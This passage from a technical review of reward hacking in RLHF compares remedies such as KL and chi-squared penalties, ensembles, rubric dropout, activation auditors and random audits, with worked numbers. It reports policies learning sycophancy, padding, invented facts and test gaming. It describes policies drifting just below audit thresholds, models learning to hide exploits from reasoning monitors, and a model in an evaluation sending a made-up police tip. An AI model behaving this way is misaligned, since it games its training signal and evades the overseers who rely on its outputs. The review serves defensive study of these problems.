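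An enforcer also lacks access to the true reward. If a developer had access to it, they would optimise it directly instead of a proxy. An enforcer may still be able to use a better measure than the developer used in training, such as Yang and colleagues' stronger judge, because it only has to check a sample of outputs. But a developer can dispute that measure too, and once penalties depend on it, developers have a reason to optimise for it.

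## Limiting exploitation by constraining the policy or repairing the reward

Developers can reduce reward hacking without agreeing on a definition of it. They can limit how far the policy moves from the base policy, which prevents it from exploiting many of the reward model's errors, or they can correct the errors. Limiting the policy can block exploits that nobody has noticed yet, but it also blocks real improvements. Correcting the reward model avoids that restriction but fixes only particular errors.

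### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty works best when the base policy rarely produces the outputs that the reward model overrates. Its main drawback is that it also prevents some improvement. In Gans's example with three outputs, the best penalty weight raises average quality from 0.743 to 0.819, but the policy would reach 0.9 if it always gave the best output. The penalty fails when overrated outputs are already common under the base policy, as in one of Wahi's examples, or when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

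Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, and early stopping can preserve a lot of quality. In Yang and colleagues' science experiment, a developer who stopped near step 200, when the stronger judge's score peaked, would have avoided the decline that followed. But the peak was not visible in the training reward, and finding it took regular tests with the more expensive judge. Choosing a penalty weight requires a similar independent measure of quality.

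### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the base policy's probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself:

chi-squared(policy, base policy) = average of (policy probability / base probability) − 1

The average is over the policy's own outputs. An output that the policy gives 500 times as often as the base policy counts as 6.2 in the KL average but as 499 in the chi-squared average. Laidlaw and colleagues credit a mainly theoretical paper by another group, Huang et al. (2024), with proposing this divergence for preference learning, in an algorithm similar to DPO. Their own objective is:

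maximise average proxy reward − λ × √chi-squared, with λ = σ × √(1 − ρ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and ρ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under that policy. The objective comes from a theorem that relates the gain in true reward to the gain in proxy reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations, the true gain is at least (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)) / ρ.

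In Gans's example, σ is 0.093 and ρ is 0.82, so λ is 0.053. The optimal policy then gives the best output 92.4% of the time and the worst 7.6%, for an average quality of 0.862. This is 0.12 higher than the base policy's average, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.08. No KL penalty achieves as high an average quality in this example. An output's probability grows exponentially with its reward under a KL penalty, but only linearly under a chi-squared penalty. The worst output's slightly higher reward therefore raises its probability much less under the chi-squared penalty.

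A badly chosen weight λ still leads to hacking. At λ = 0.014, about a quarter of the recommended value, the optimal policy gives the worst output every time. Developers also can't calculate ρ without the true reward.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model test, the policy trained without a penalty earned a true reward of 9.16, compared with 16.37 for the base policy. The policy trained with a KL penalty earned 16.81, and the one trained with a chi-squared penalty earned 16.94. These are medians of five runs at the best weight for each penalty. They are strong evidence for using some penalty, but the difference between the two penalties (0.13) is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27).

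In longer tasks, it mattered much more whether the penalty compared only the policies' choices or also the states they reached. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, the proxy reward overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's choices, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the choices alone gave true rewards of −73,400 (KL) and −74,800 (chi-squared), both worse than the base policy's −72,600. Penalties that also covered the states reached gave −48,900 (KL) and −47,600 (chi-squared).

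For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two versions are identical, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. The version that covers states needs a second network to estimate how much more often the policy reaches each state than the base policy does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that this network received too little training in the original implementation, so the policy still visited states that the base policy rarely reached.

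### Training against a set of plausible rewards

Instead of trusting one proxy, developers can train a policy to do well under every reward that the proxy leaves plausible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers all rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy under the base policy. It maximises the lowest average reward that any of them would give the policy. Up to a constant and a scale factor, that lowest average is:

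ρ × m − √(1 − ρ²) × √(chi-squared − m²)

Here m is the policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the base policy's average. Raising the proxy reward by m standard deviations requires a chi-squared divergence of at least m², and the objective penalises only movement beyond that minimum. It does slightly better in Gans's example:

| Method | Best output | Middle output | Worst output | Average quality |
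|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 |
| KL penalty, best possible weight | 79.4% | 10.7% | 9.8% | 0.819 |
| Chi-squared penalty, recommended weight | 92.4% | 0% | 7.6% | 0.862 |
| Worst case over correlated rewards | 94.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 0.870 |

The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which is unknown in practice. The paper tries several values and keeps the policy with the best worst-case reward, which led to ρ = 0.4 in its language model test. If the set of rewards is too broad, the policy becomes overly cautious, so the paper also tests a narrower set in which every reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking in traffic. This version lost some of its advantage when the reward used for evaluation depended on features missing from training.

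Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that maximising the worst-case reward is too cautious. They instead minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the highest reward any policy could earn under the same plausible reward function. They count a reward function as plausible if its scores for the answers to a prompt differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total.

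Suppose the proxy scores three answers at 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. The policy with the best worst-case reward gives each of the first two answers half the time. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret gives the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. Its worst-case regret is 0.75, compared with 1 for always giving the top answer and 1.5 for the even split.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that their regret method earns at least as much true reward as the more cautious one when the proxy ranks the answers correctly. In reward hacking, however, the proxy usually ranks a bad answer highest. If the top answer in the example were an exploit, the regret method would give it 75% of the time instead of 50%. The theorem is therefore of little relevance to reward hacking, and support for the method has to come from experiments.

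They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and measured it with a separate reward model. These are the highest gold rewards that each method reached, relative to the policy before training and averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, average score minus disagreement | 1.00 |
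| BSPO, which discourages unfamiliar outputs | 0.96 |
| Ensemble, average score | 0.94 |
| InfoRM, a different way of training the reward model | 0.87 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

The regret method adds a small bonus to the rewards in GRPO, which takes very little computation. But the comparison may overstate its advantage, because Wang, Liu and Blanchet used the gold reward model to set the initial δ and tune other settings. Comparing peaks also assumes that developers know when to stop training, and none of the training objectives included an explicit KL penalty. Even so, the other five remedies in the table all peaked below both PPO and GRPO, the baselines without any remedy.

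### After a repair, the policy moves to the next error

Fixing a known exploit may not help much if the policy can reach another. In the earlier question about the South African president, suppose the base policy gives each of two overrated answers a probability of 0.1%. The reward model scores the flattering answer 8 and a padded answer 6, while the correct answer still scores 2.

With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.5), the optimal policy gives the flattering answer 98% of the time. If the developer lowers that answer's score to 0, the policy gives the padded answer 90% of the time and the correct one only 9%. With β = 1, the same repair raises the share of correct answers from 35% to 67%. Repairs therefore work better when combined with a limit on the policy.

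### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose that three reward models score four answers:

| Answer | Quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Better answer in an unusual style | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Padded answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
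| Confident wrong answer | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3 |

If the confident wrong answer is left out, choosing by the mean score selects the padded answer, because one model's very large error outweighs the other two models' correct scores. Choosing by the minimum score selects the ordinary correct answer instead, but misses the better one, which one model underrates. When the confident wrong answer is included, both rules select it, because all three models overrate it.

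The same limit applies to random errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.7, averaging three models reduces the variance of the error by 20%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 30%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors. Even models from different developers share errors. All five that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a flat wrong answer to a hedged one.

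Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help mitigate overoptimisation, and in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that they mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The 2026 results are less favourable. Besides the low peaks in the table above, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that an ensemble improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward. Developers also have to train and run every extra model.

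### Removing length and other known biases

Other repairs target a specific feature. ODIN (2024) splits the reward into a part that depends on length and a part that doesn't, so that developers can train the policy on the second part alone. This assumes that the two can be separated, but a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more information.

Causal reward models aim more generally for scores that do not change when only a spurious feature changes. Testing this directly would require pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, but *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into an otherwise equivalent one of length 50. Its method therefore enforces a weaker condition, that scores be statistically independent of length.

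Making reward scores statistically independent of length is necessary but not sufficient to remove length's effect on the reward. Suppose a reward model adds a point to long answers and subtracts one from short answers on medical questions, and does the reverse in mathematics. With an even mix of questions and lengths, the scores are independent of length overall, yet length changes every score. A policy could still learn to pad its medical answers.

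*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features inside the reward model. On preferred answers to mathematics problems, average reward had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across length groups. That is a good result for the length bias it targets, but an average over ordinary answers can't rule out exploits in the unusual answers that a trained policy produces.

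Bayesian reward models estimate how uncertain each score is, so that developers can penalise uncertain scores. Like ensembles, they offer little protection when the training comparisons consistently favour the wrong answer, because the model then gives that answer a high score with low uncertainty.

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer calculates the score. To find the direction that represents length, they average h over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. They then remove that direction, p, from every answer:

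corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

If h were (3, 4) and p were (0, 1), the corrected h would be (3, 0). The unchanged last layer then scores the answer using the corrected h. This method needs little labelled data and can remove several directions at once.

The correction reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the correction for hedging, the reward models preferred a direct answer on questions they ranked correctly and a hedged answer on questions they ranked incorrectly, as a developer would want. But the method did not work well on sycophancy or on preferences for particular models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases are entangled with real signs of quality, so removing one direction may redirect the bias instead of eliminating it.

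Repairs can also overcorrect, as happened with the recent reward models that penalised padded correct answers. Even when scores are uncorrelated with length across all prompts, they can still depend on length among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that best-of-n compares.

### Dropping rubric criteria at random

Developers who score answers with a written rubric can make exploits less reliable without identifying them. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria applied to all 16 answers to a prompt, so their scores stayed comparable. The AI judge still graded the full rubric in one call, so the method required no extra judging.

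On average, removing criteria at random leaves the ranking of answers unchanged and only adds noise. The noise is greatest for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on one heavily weighted criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Noisier rewards should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

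These are the stronger judge's scores for the policy with 8 billion parameters:

| Test | Best score, full rubric | Best score, 50% dropped | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On the science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points with the full rubric. A developer who could find the peak would do better to stop there, even with the full rubric, than to continue training with dropout. Dropout is more useful when no stronger judge is available. Removing 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7%, below the full-rubric result, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

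Random dropout often removes a criterion but leaves a duplicate of it. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped similar criteria and dropped each group together, which raised the later scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these figures come from single runs, and results varied enough in the one repeated setting to warrant caution. Two runs of ordinary 50% dropout on medical questions, with a 4-billion-parameter policy, scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The full rubric scored 23.2%, so only one run showed a gain, of 3 points. Grouped dropout scored lower than ordinary dropout in the earlier pair of runs but higher in the later pair. The 7-point gain on science questions is harder to attribute to chance.

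### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

Many exploits arise because the reward model was not trained on outputs like the policy's, and new comparisons address this. Each extra round probably helps less than the one before. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the gain from k rounds grows with log k, so the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the tenth 0.11.

Each round also requires new labels and a new reward model. R2M, a method by Huang and colleagues, requires neither. They consider full retraining at every step too computationally demanding, so R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and updates only a small part of the reward model after each training step. Adding R2M to the reinforcement learning algorithm raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark scored by an AI judge, by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. With a correction for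 answer length, the gain was 2.9 to 6.1 points, which suggests that some of the improvement came from longer answers.

R2M uses no new human judgements. For each prompt, it treats the answer with the highest current score as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. So if the reward model already overrates an exploit, the update can reinforce the mistake.

Human comparisons avoid this only when raters recognise the exploit. If the trained policy misleads raters, as it did in Wen and colleagues' study, their fresh comparisons could train the new reward model to score misleading arguments even higher.

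## Detecting exploitation and penalising it during training

A developer who notices an exploit during training can stop the run, discard the affected outputs or lower their reward. The exploit raises the proxy reward, so that reward alone cannot reveal it. Detectors therefore use other evidence, such as a better measure of quality, how small edits to an output change its score, or a model's activations.

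A detector's recall is the share of exploits it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent outputs it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged outputs that are exploits.

### Comparing the score with a better measure

The simplest detector compares the proxy and gold rewards of the same outputs and raises an alarm when they stop correlating. Scoring every output with the gold reward may be impractical, but a sample is enough. Wang and colleagues scored 10% of their training outputs this way for monitoring and did not let the scores affect training.

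*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) turns the comparison into decision rules. One rule estimates the usual correlation between proxy and true reward from early training, recomputes it over windows of 50 time steps, and raises an alarm if it has fallen by more than 0.5. Another tracks the ratio of proxy to true reward and flags episodes in which it departs too far from normal. Combined with four other detectors, these rules had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. Reward hacking occurred in 21.3% of those episodes, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 6%. However, the researchers tested the detectors in video games, grid worlds and simulated robots, where they could define and measure a true objective, and not on learned reward models.

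In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, the same team (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) extended the work to language models. They trained models to write summaries that a GPT-4 judge would score highly. Over ten checkpoints, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Their rule raises an alarm when the drop exceeds its usual size by two standard deviations, which happened at checkpoint 4. Across all their experiments, alarms came a median of three checkpoints before the policy's win rate with human raters fell below 50%.

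It is unclear how much warning a developer would get. The monitoring protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them, which is inconsistent with an alarm at checkpoint 4. Akter and colleagues also say that monitoring needs no new human labels after calibration, but computing a correlation with human scores requires collecting those scores.

Correlation misses some exploits. If every answer in a batch gains the same undeserved point, the correlation doesn't change. Comparing averages would reveal the problem, as it did in Yang and colleagues' rubric experiments.

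### Changing the format and scoring again

A stress test needs no gold reward. Akter and colleagues edit an output, have the judge score it again, and look at which edits lower the score. They make five versions with a different format, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and five versions with different wording in the same format. The reformatted versions stay within 5% of the original length, and automatic checks reject any version whose meaning has changed too much. The test then compares two differences:

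D(format) = original score − average score of the reformatted versions

D(content) = original score − average score of the reworded versions

G = D(format) / (D(format) + D(content))

Outputs with a G above 0.6 are flagged. In one example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. Its differences were 0.08 and 0.15, so G was 0.35 and the summary passed. The judge gave a repetitive summary full of headers and bullet points 8.2, but people gave it 5.1. Its differences were 0.31 and −0.12, so G was 1.63 and the summary was flagged.

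Akter and colleagues state that G always lies between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when rewording raises the score, because D(content) is then negative. If the differences were 0.10 for format and −0.20 for content, G would be −1 and the output would pass, even though only its format was helping its score. G also doesn't reflect the size of the differences. Values of 0.02 and 0.01 give 0.67, so the test would flag an answer whose format hardly affected its score.

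Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with correlation tracking and a check for invalid reasoning. They tested this system on 1,200 pairs of answers that three people had labelled, of which 17.1% showed exploitation. They report a precision of 74.2%, a recall of 78.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. The precision and recall may be slightly too high, because they are identical to the results for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Another table gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system on the same pairs.

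Stricter checks on the edits reduced the false-alarm rate to 3.1% but lowered recall to 71.3%. When the reformatted versions failed the checks, which happened in 5.8% of cases, the false-alarm rate rose to 18.3%. A fallback procedure that includes human spot checks brought it down to 4.2%.

The stress test detects exploits that depend on format, but it misses most others. This is the recall of each method on different exploits:

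| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation tracking | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident invention | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The test would probably have missed the false details that Wang and colleagues' policies learnt to supply, because turning bullet points into paragraphs doesn't remove an invented fact. Correlation tracking is much better at catching these exploits, provided that the people supplying the comparison scores can recognise the errors, which Wen and colleagues' raters often couldn't.

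### Reading a model's activations

A reward model's last layer calculates the score from numbers called activations, which can contain signs of an exploit that the score doesn't show. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, the auditor, to estimate from these activations the probability that an answer is genuine.

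The auditor's test set had 500 genuine and 500 exploitative answers, all with a reward above 0.85. The reward model could not distinguish the two groups, with average scores of 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21, the widest gap of the three.

Beigi and colleagues report false-alarm rates of 4.4% to 6.8% and miss rates of 5.2% to 8.6%, depending on the task, and an AUC of 0.79 to 0.84. AUC is the probability that the auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit. These results cannot all come from one test. On sycophancy, a detector with 6.8% false alarms and 8.6% misses would have an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.932 × 0.914), but the reported AUC is 0.82. On length bias, the minimum would be 0.89, but the reported AUC is 0.79. Beigi and colleagues don't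 explain the discrepancy, so developers shouldn't count on error rates this low.

An auditor is also less reliable at detecting exploits unlike those in its training data. When Beigi and colleagues trained one on sycophancy and tested it on length bias, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between either of these exploits and cheating on programming tests.

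Other groups, including Wen and colleagues with their activation detector, report less favourable results. In Akter and colleagues' comparison, a probe (a small classifier that usually takes activations as input) scored 0.651 on F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, while their combined system scored 0.734. Huang and colleagues found that a policy's activations were more alike for answers with the same human label than for answers with different labels. This suggests that activations contain information about quality, but it is harder to extract that information reliably for exploits nobody has labelled.

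### Most flags can be innocent

Even with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, most flagged outputs can be false alarms if exploits are rare. Suppose a policy produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are exploits. With the 78.6% recall that Akter and colleagues report, the detector finds 79 of the 100 exploits. It also flags 6.2% of the 9,900 non-exploits, or 614, so 89% of the 693 flagged outputs are false alarms.

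| Exploits among 10,000 outputs | Exploits flagged | Innocent outputs flagged | Innocent share of flags | Innocent share with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,710 (17.1%, as in the test data) | 1,344 | 514 | 28% | 17% |
| 500 (5%) | 393 | 589 | 60% | 45% |
| 100 (1%) | 79 | 614 | 89% | 81% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 619 | 99% | 98% |

For half of the flags to be correct when 1% of outputs are exploits, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.8%.

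Such a detector can still show that something has changed. If exploits went from 0.1% to 5% of outputs, the share of flagged outputs would rise from 6.3% to 9.8%, which a developer would see clearly in 10,000 outputs. This works only if the false-alarm rate stays constant while the policy's style changes.

Developers can also check only the highest-scoring outputs, where exploits are more common. Among answers with a reward above 0.85, Beigi and colleagues counted 74 exploits and 32 genuine answers for sycophancy, 109 and 10 for length bias, and 303 and 2 for programming. If exploits were as common as they were for sycophancy, about 97% of the example detector's flags would be correct, assuming that its error rates were the same for high-scoring answers.

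False alarms do more damage when a flag automatically lowers the reward. Random false alarms only add noise, but if they fall mainly on answers with useful headings, the policy learns to leave the headings out. An imperfect detector can still improve training. Akter and colleagues responded to alarms by cutting the scores of format exploits by 20%, switching judges at random or filtering the data, and the policy's win rate with human raters rose from 52.1% to 60.4%.

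### Training an auditor against a model that looks for exploits

Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues' full method, produces its own exploits for the auditor to learn from. A second language model, the hacker, tries to earn a high score from a fixed reward model while appearing genuine to the auditor. Its objective is:

reward + 0.5 × log A − KL penalty

Here A is the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. The middle term penalises the hacker by 0.05 points at A = 0.9 and by 1.15 points at A = 0.1.

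The auditor learns from examples of genuine answers and exploits. The genuine answers are ones that people preferred in the reward model's training data, and Beigi and colleagues also checked them with a separate measure for each task. The exploits come from the hacker, but some of its high-scoring answers may be good, so the researchers select exploits with a suspicion score, S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C is 1 if, in the reward model's activations, the hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the hacker's answer 4, then G is 2. If C is 0.2, S is then 1.6.

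An excellent answer in an unfamiliar style could also have a high S, so some training labels may be wrong. C contributes fairly little, since removing it lowered the auditor's average AUC from 0.82 to 0.78.

The auditor and the hacker train in alternation. At first the auditor gets one update for every five of the hacker's, and later it gets one only when the hacker is evading it. A store of up to 1,000 earlier outputs that were hard to detect keeps the auditor from forgetting old exploits.

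In the final stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy with this reward:

reward × A^γ, with γ = 2 for sycophancy and length, and γ = 3 for programming

At γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. This assumes rewards are positive. If an exploit with A = 0.21 had a reward of −2, the same multiplication would raise it to −0.09. Developers who use this method therefore have to set the zero point of the scores low enough to keep rewards positive.

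These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Programming tasks gamed | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
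| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor removed most of the sycophancy that PPO had added and kept almost all of the gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers helped less, so the auditor's advantage doesn't come only from better examples. The same pattern held for two other models with 7 billion parameters. But the policy still gamed nearly five times as many programming tasks as it had before training. Beigi and colleagues argue that a frozen auditor is enough because it has already faced a hacker trying to evade it. A policy trained for much longer might find more exploits that the auditor misses.

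Exploits also spread between tasks more easily than the ability to detect them. Beigi and colleagues trained a hacker only to game programming tests, and its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. An auditor trained on one of these tasks could hardly recognise exploits in the other. Training on all three tasks together gave almost as much protection as training for each one separately, but it requires developers to know the tasks in advance.

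### Random audits and fines

Developers can also penalise exploits without training a detector, by checking a sample of outputs against the gold reward and fining those that the proxy overrated. Wang and colleagues tested this on a Qwen policy with a Qwen-based proxy. An output that escapes the audit earns its proxy reward. An audited output earns:

gold reward − F × max(0, rent − tolerance)

Rent is again the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and F sets the size of the fine. The tolerance is the 90th percentile of rent in the base policy's outputs, so that the proxy's ordinary errors mostly incur no fine.

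Suppose an output has a proxy reward of 2 and a gold reward of 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.5. Its rent is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which exceeds the tolerance by 1. If the penalty F is 20, the output receives a reward of 2 when it isn't audited and 0.5 − 20 = −19.5 when it is.

Wang and colleagues compared auditing 2% of outputs with F at 50, 5% with F at 20, and 20% with F at 5. The audit probability times F is 1 in every case, so the policy loses an average of 1 point for each point of excess rent. Their competing prediction came from the economist Gary Becker's model of deterrence, under which the three settings should work equally well.

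But the incentives are not quite equal, because an audit also replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward. The output in the example receives an average reward of 0.97 with 2% audits, 0.93 with 5% and 0.70 with 20%. Wang and colleagues therefore added a control with 5% audits and no fine.

The gold reward was now part of training and so no longer a neutral measure of success. They instead had two AI judges from Google's Gemma family compare each final policy's answers with the base policy's on 300 prompts:

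| Training | Share audited | F | Win rate over base policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Random audits, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every output | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |
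| Length penalty | 0% | none | 60.4% | 0.60 |
| Lower score of two proxies | 0% | none | 61.4% | 0.22 |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones. Across the three settings with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. Most of the improvement came between audit frequencies of 2% and 5%, with little between 5% and 20%. Each setting had only three runs, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain.

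Rare large penalties probably fail because they make training unstable. Each training step used 512 outputs, so a 2% audit rate meant about ten audits per step. The algorithm updates the model using each output's advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the output was than its alternatives. Advantages went as low as −28.7 at the 2% audit rate, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. A few heavily penalised outputs could therefore dominate an update.

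More frequent audits also give the policy more information about the gold reward, which could explain some of the improvement. The control without a fine raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with the fine, so Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence accounts for most of the effect. That seems reasonable for 5% audits, but they did not run the same control at 20%, where the gold reward enters training four times as often.

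The 2% setting halved the capture index but hardly changed the win rate. The policy collected less undeserved proxy reward, but its final gold reward was 1.72, about the same as the 1.67 reached without audits, so reducing exploitation is not enough to make answers better.

According to the judges, the length penalty and the two-proxy ensemble both produced worse policies than no remedy. The penalty cut answers to an average of 152 tokens, while answers grew to an average of 728 with the ensemble. The ensemble's result depends on the measure, because its gold reward was slightly higher than without audits (1.78). Each remedy had only two runs, and the penalty was tested at only one strength, which is weak evidence about length penalties in general.

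All the audit experiments used this one pair of small models. An audit also depends on the quality of its gold reward, so an audit that relies on easily misled human raters would not penalise the outputs that mislead them.

### Audits that a policy can anticipate

Developers can audit the most suspicious outputs instead of a random sample. Wang and colleagues did this by comparing the training proxy's scores with those of a second proxy from another model family. They audited any output that the training proxy scored higher by more than a fixed threshold, which they set to select 5% of the base policy's outputs. As the policy changed, the two proxies disagreed more often, and the share of outputs audited rose to 8.2%.

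Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any method that audited only part of the output. Their win rate was 2.3 points higher than that of random 5% audits, but the 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 5.3. Over 600 steps, targeted auditing used about 25,000 audits and random 5% auditing about 15,000. The gain per thousand audits was almost the same, at 0.26 points for targeted audits and 0.28 for random 5% audits. The number of random audits is predictable, and they need no second proxy. But doing more of them isn't an efficient substitute for targeting, since random 20% auditing used about 61,000 audits and had a lower win rate than targeted auditing.

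A policy can also learn to stay just below a fixed audit threshold. Economists look for this behaviour in tax data by counting how many people report incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues applied the same method to the disagreement between the two proxies. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores outside a narrow window below the threshold, then compared the number of outputs inside the window with the number the curve predicted.

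Under targeted audits, the window contained 3.7% more outputs than predicted, with an interval of 0.1% to 7.5%. Under random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points has an interval of −0.2 to 7.6, so the data don't rule out zero effect. The overall share of audited outputs went up, so if the policy did learn to avoid audits, it did so only near the threshold.

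According to Wang and colleagues, Gans and Holden (2026) studied when random checks deter AI agents that can conceal their actions. Wang and colleagues cite this work for the view that predictable rules encourage agents to stay just below the threshold. Penalising what a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide an exploit instead of abandoning it, as Baker and colleagues found in 2025 with a monitor that read models' reasoning.

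## Judging a model's exploit by its intent or its permission

Audits and fines apply equally to all undeserved reward, however it arose. But when people judge one another, they usually ask whether someone meant to cheat and whether the rules allowed what they did.

For a language model, a rule about intent could refer to the designer's intention, the model's own aim or what the instructions permitted. Suppose a designer asks for a program that sorts lists, and the model writes one that recognises the lists in the tests and returns stored answers. The designer intended a program that sorts. The model may have aimed to pass the tests or may have reproduced a pattern from its training data without any aim. The instructions may have forbidden stored answers, allowed them or not mentioned them.

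Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) describes a real case from an evaluation at Anthropic, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out examples of interaction with web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in a form with a made-up tip and sent it to the police, where it ended up as spam. Anthropic didn't want this, but its instructions, which prohibited several sensitive actions, didn't mention forms. The model apparently aimed to finish its demonstration. Exame notes that such cases don't by themselves show a general intention to deceive.

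### Exploits without an aim

Best-of-n sampling can increase exploitation without changing a model's aims. In the earlier example about the South African president, keeping the best of 1,000 draws instead of taking a single draw raises the chance of getting the overrated, flattering answer from 0.1% to 63%. The developer has changed only n, so the model's weights, and any aims it has, are the same in both cases.

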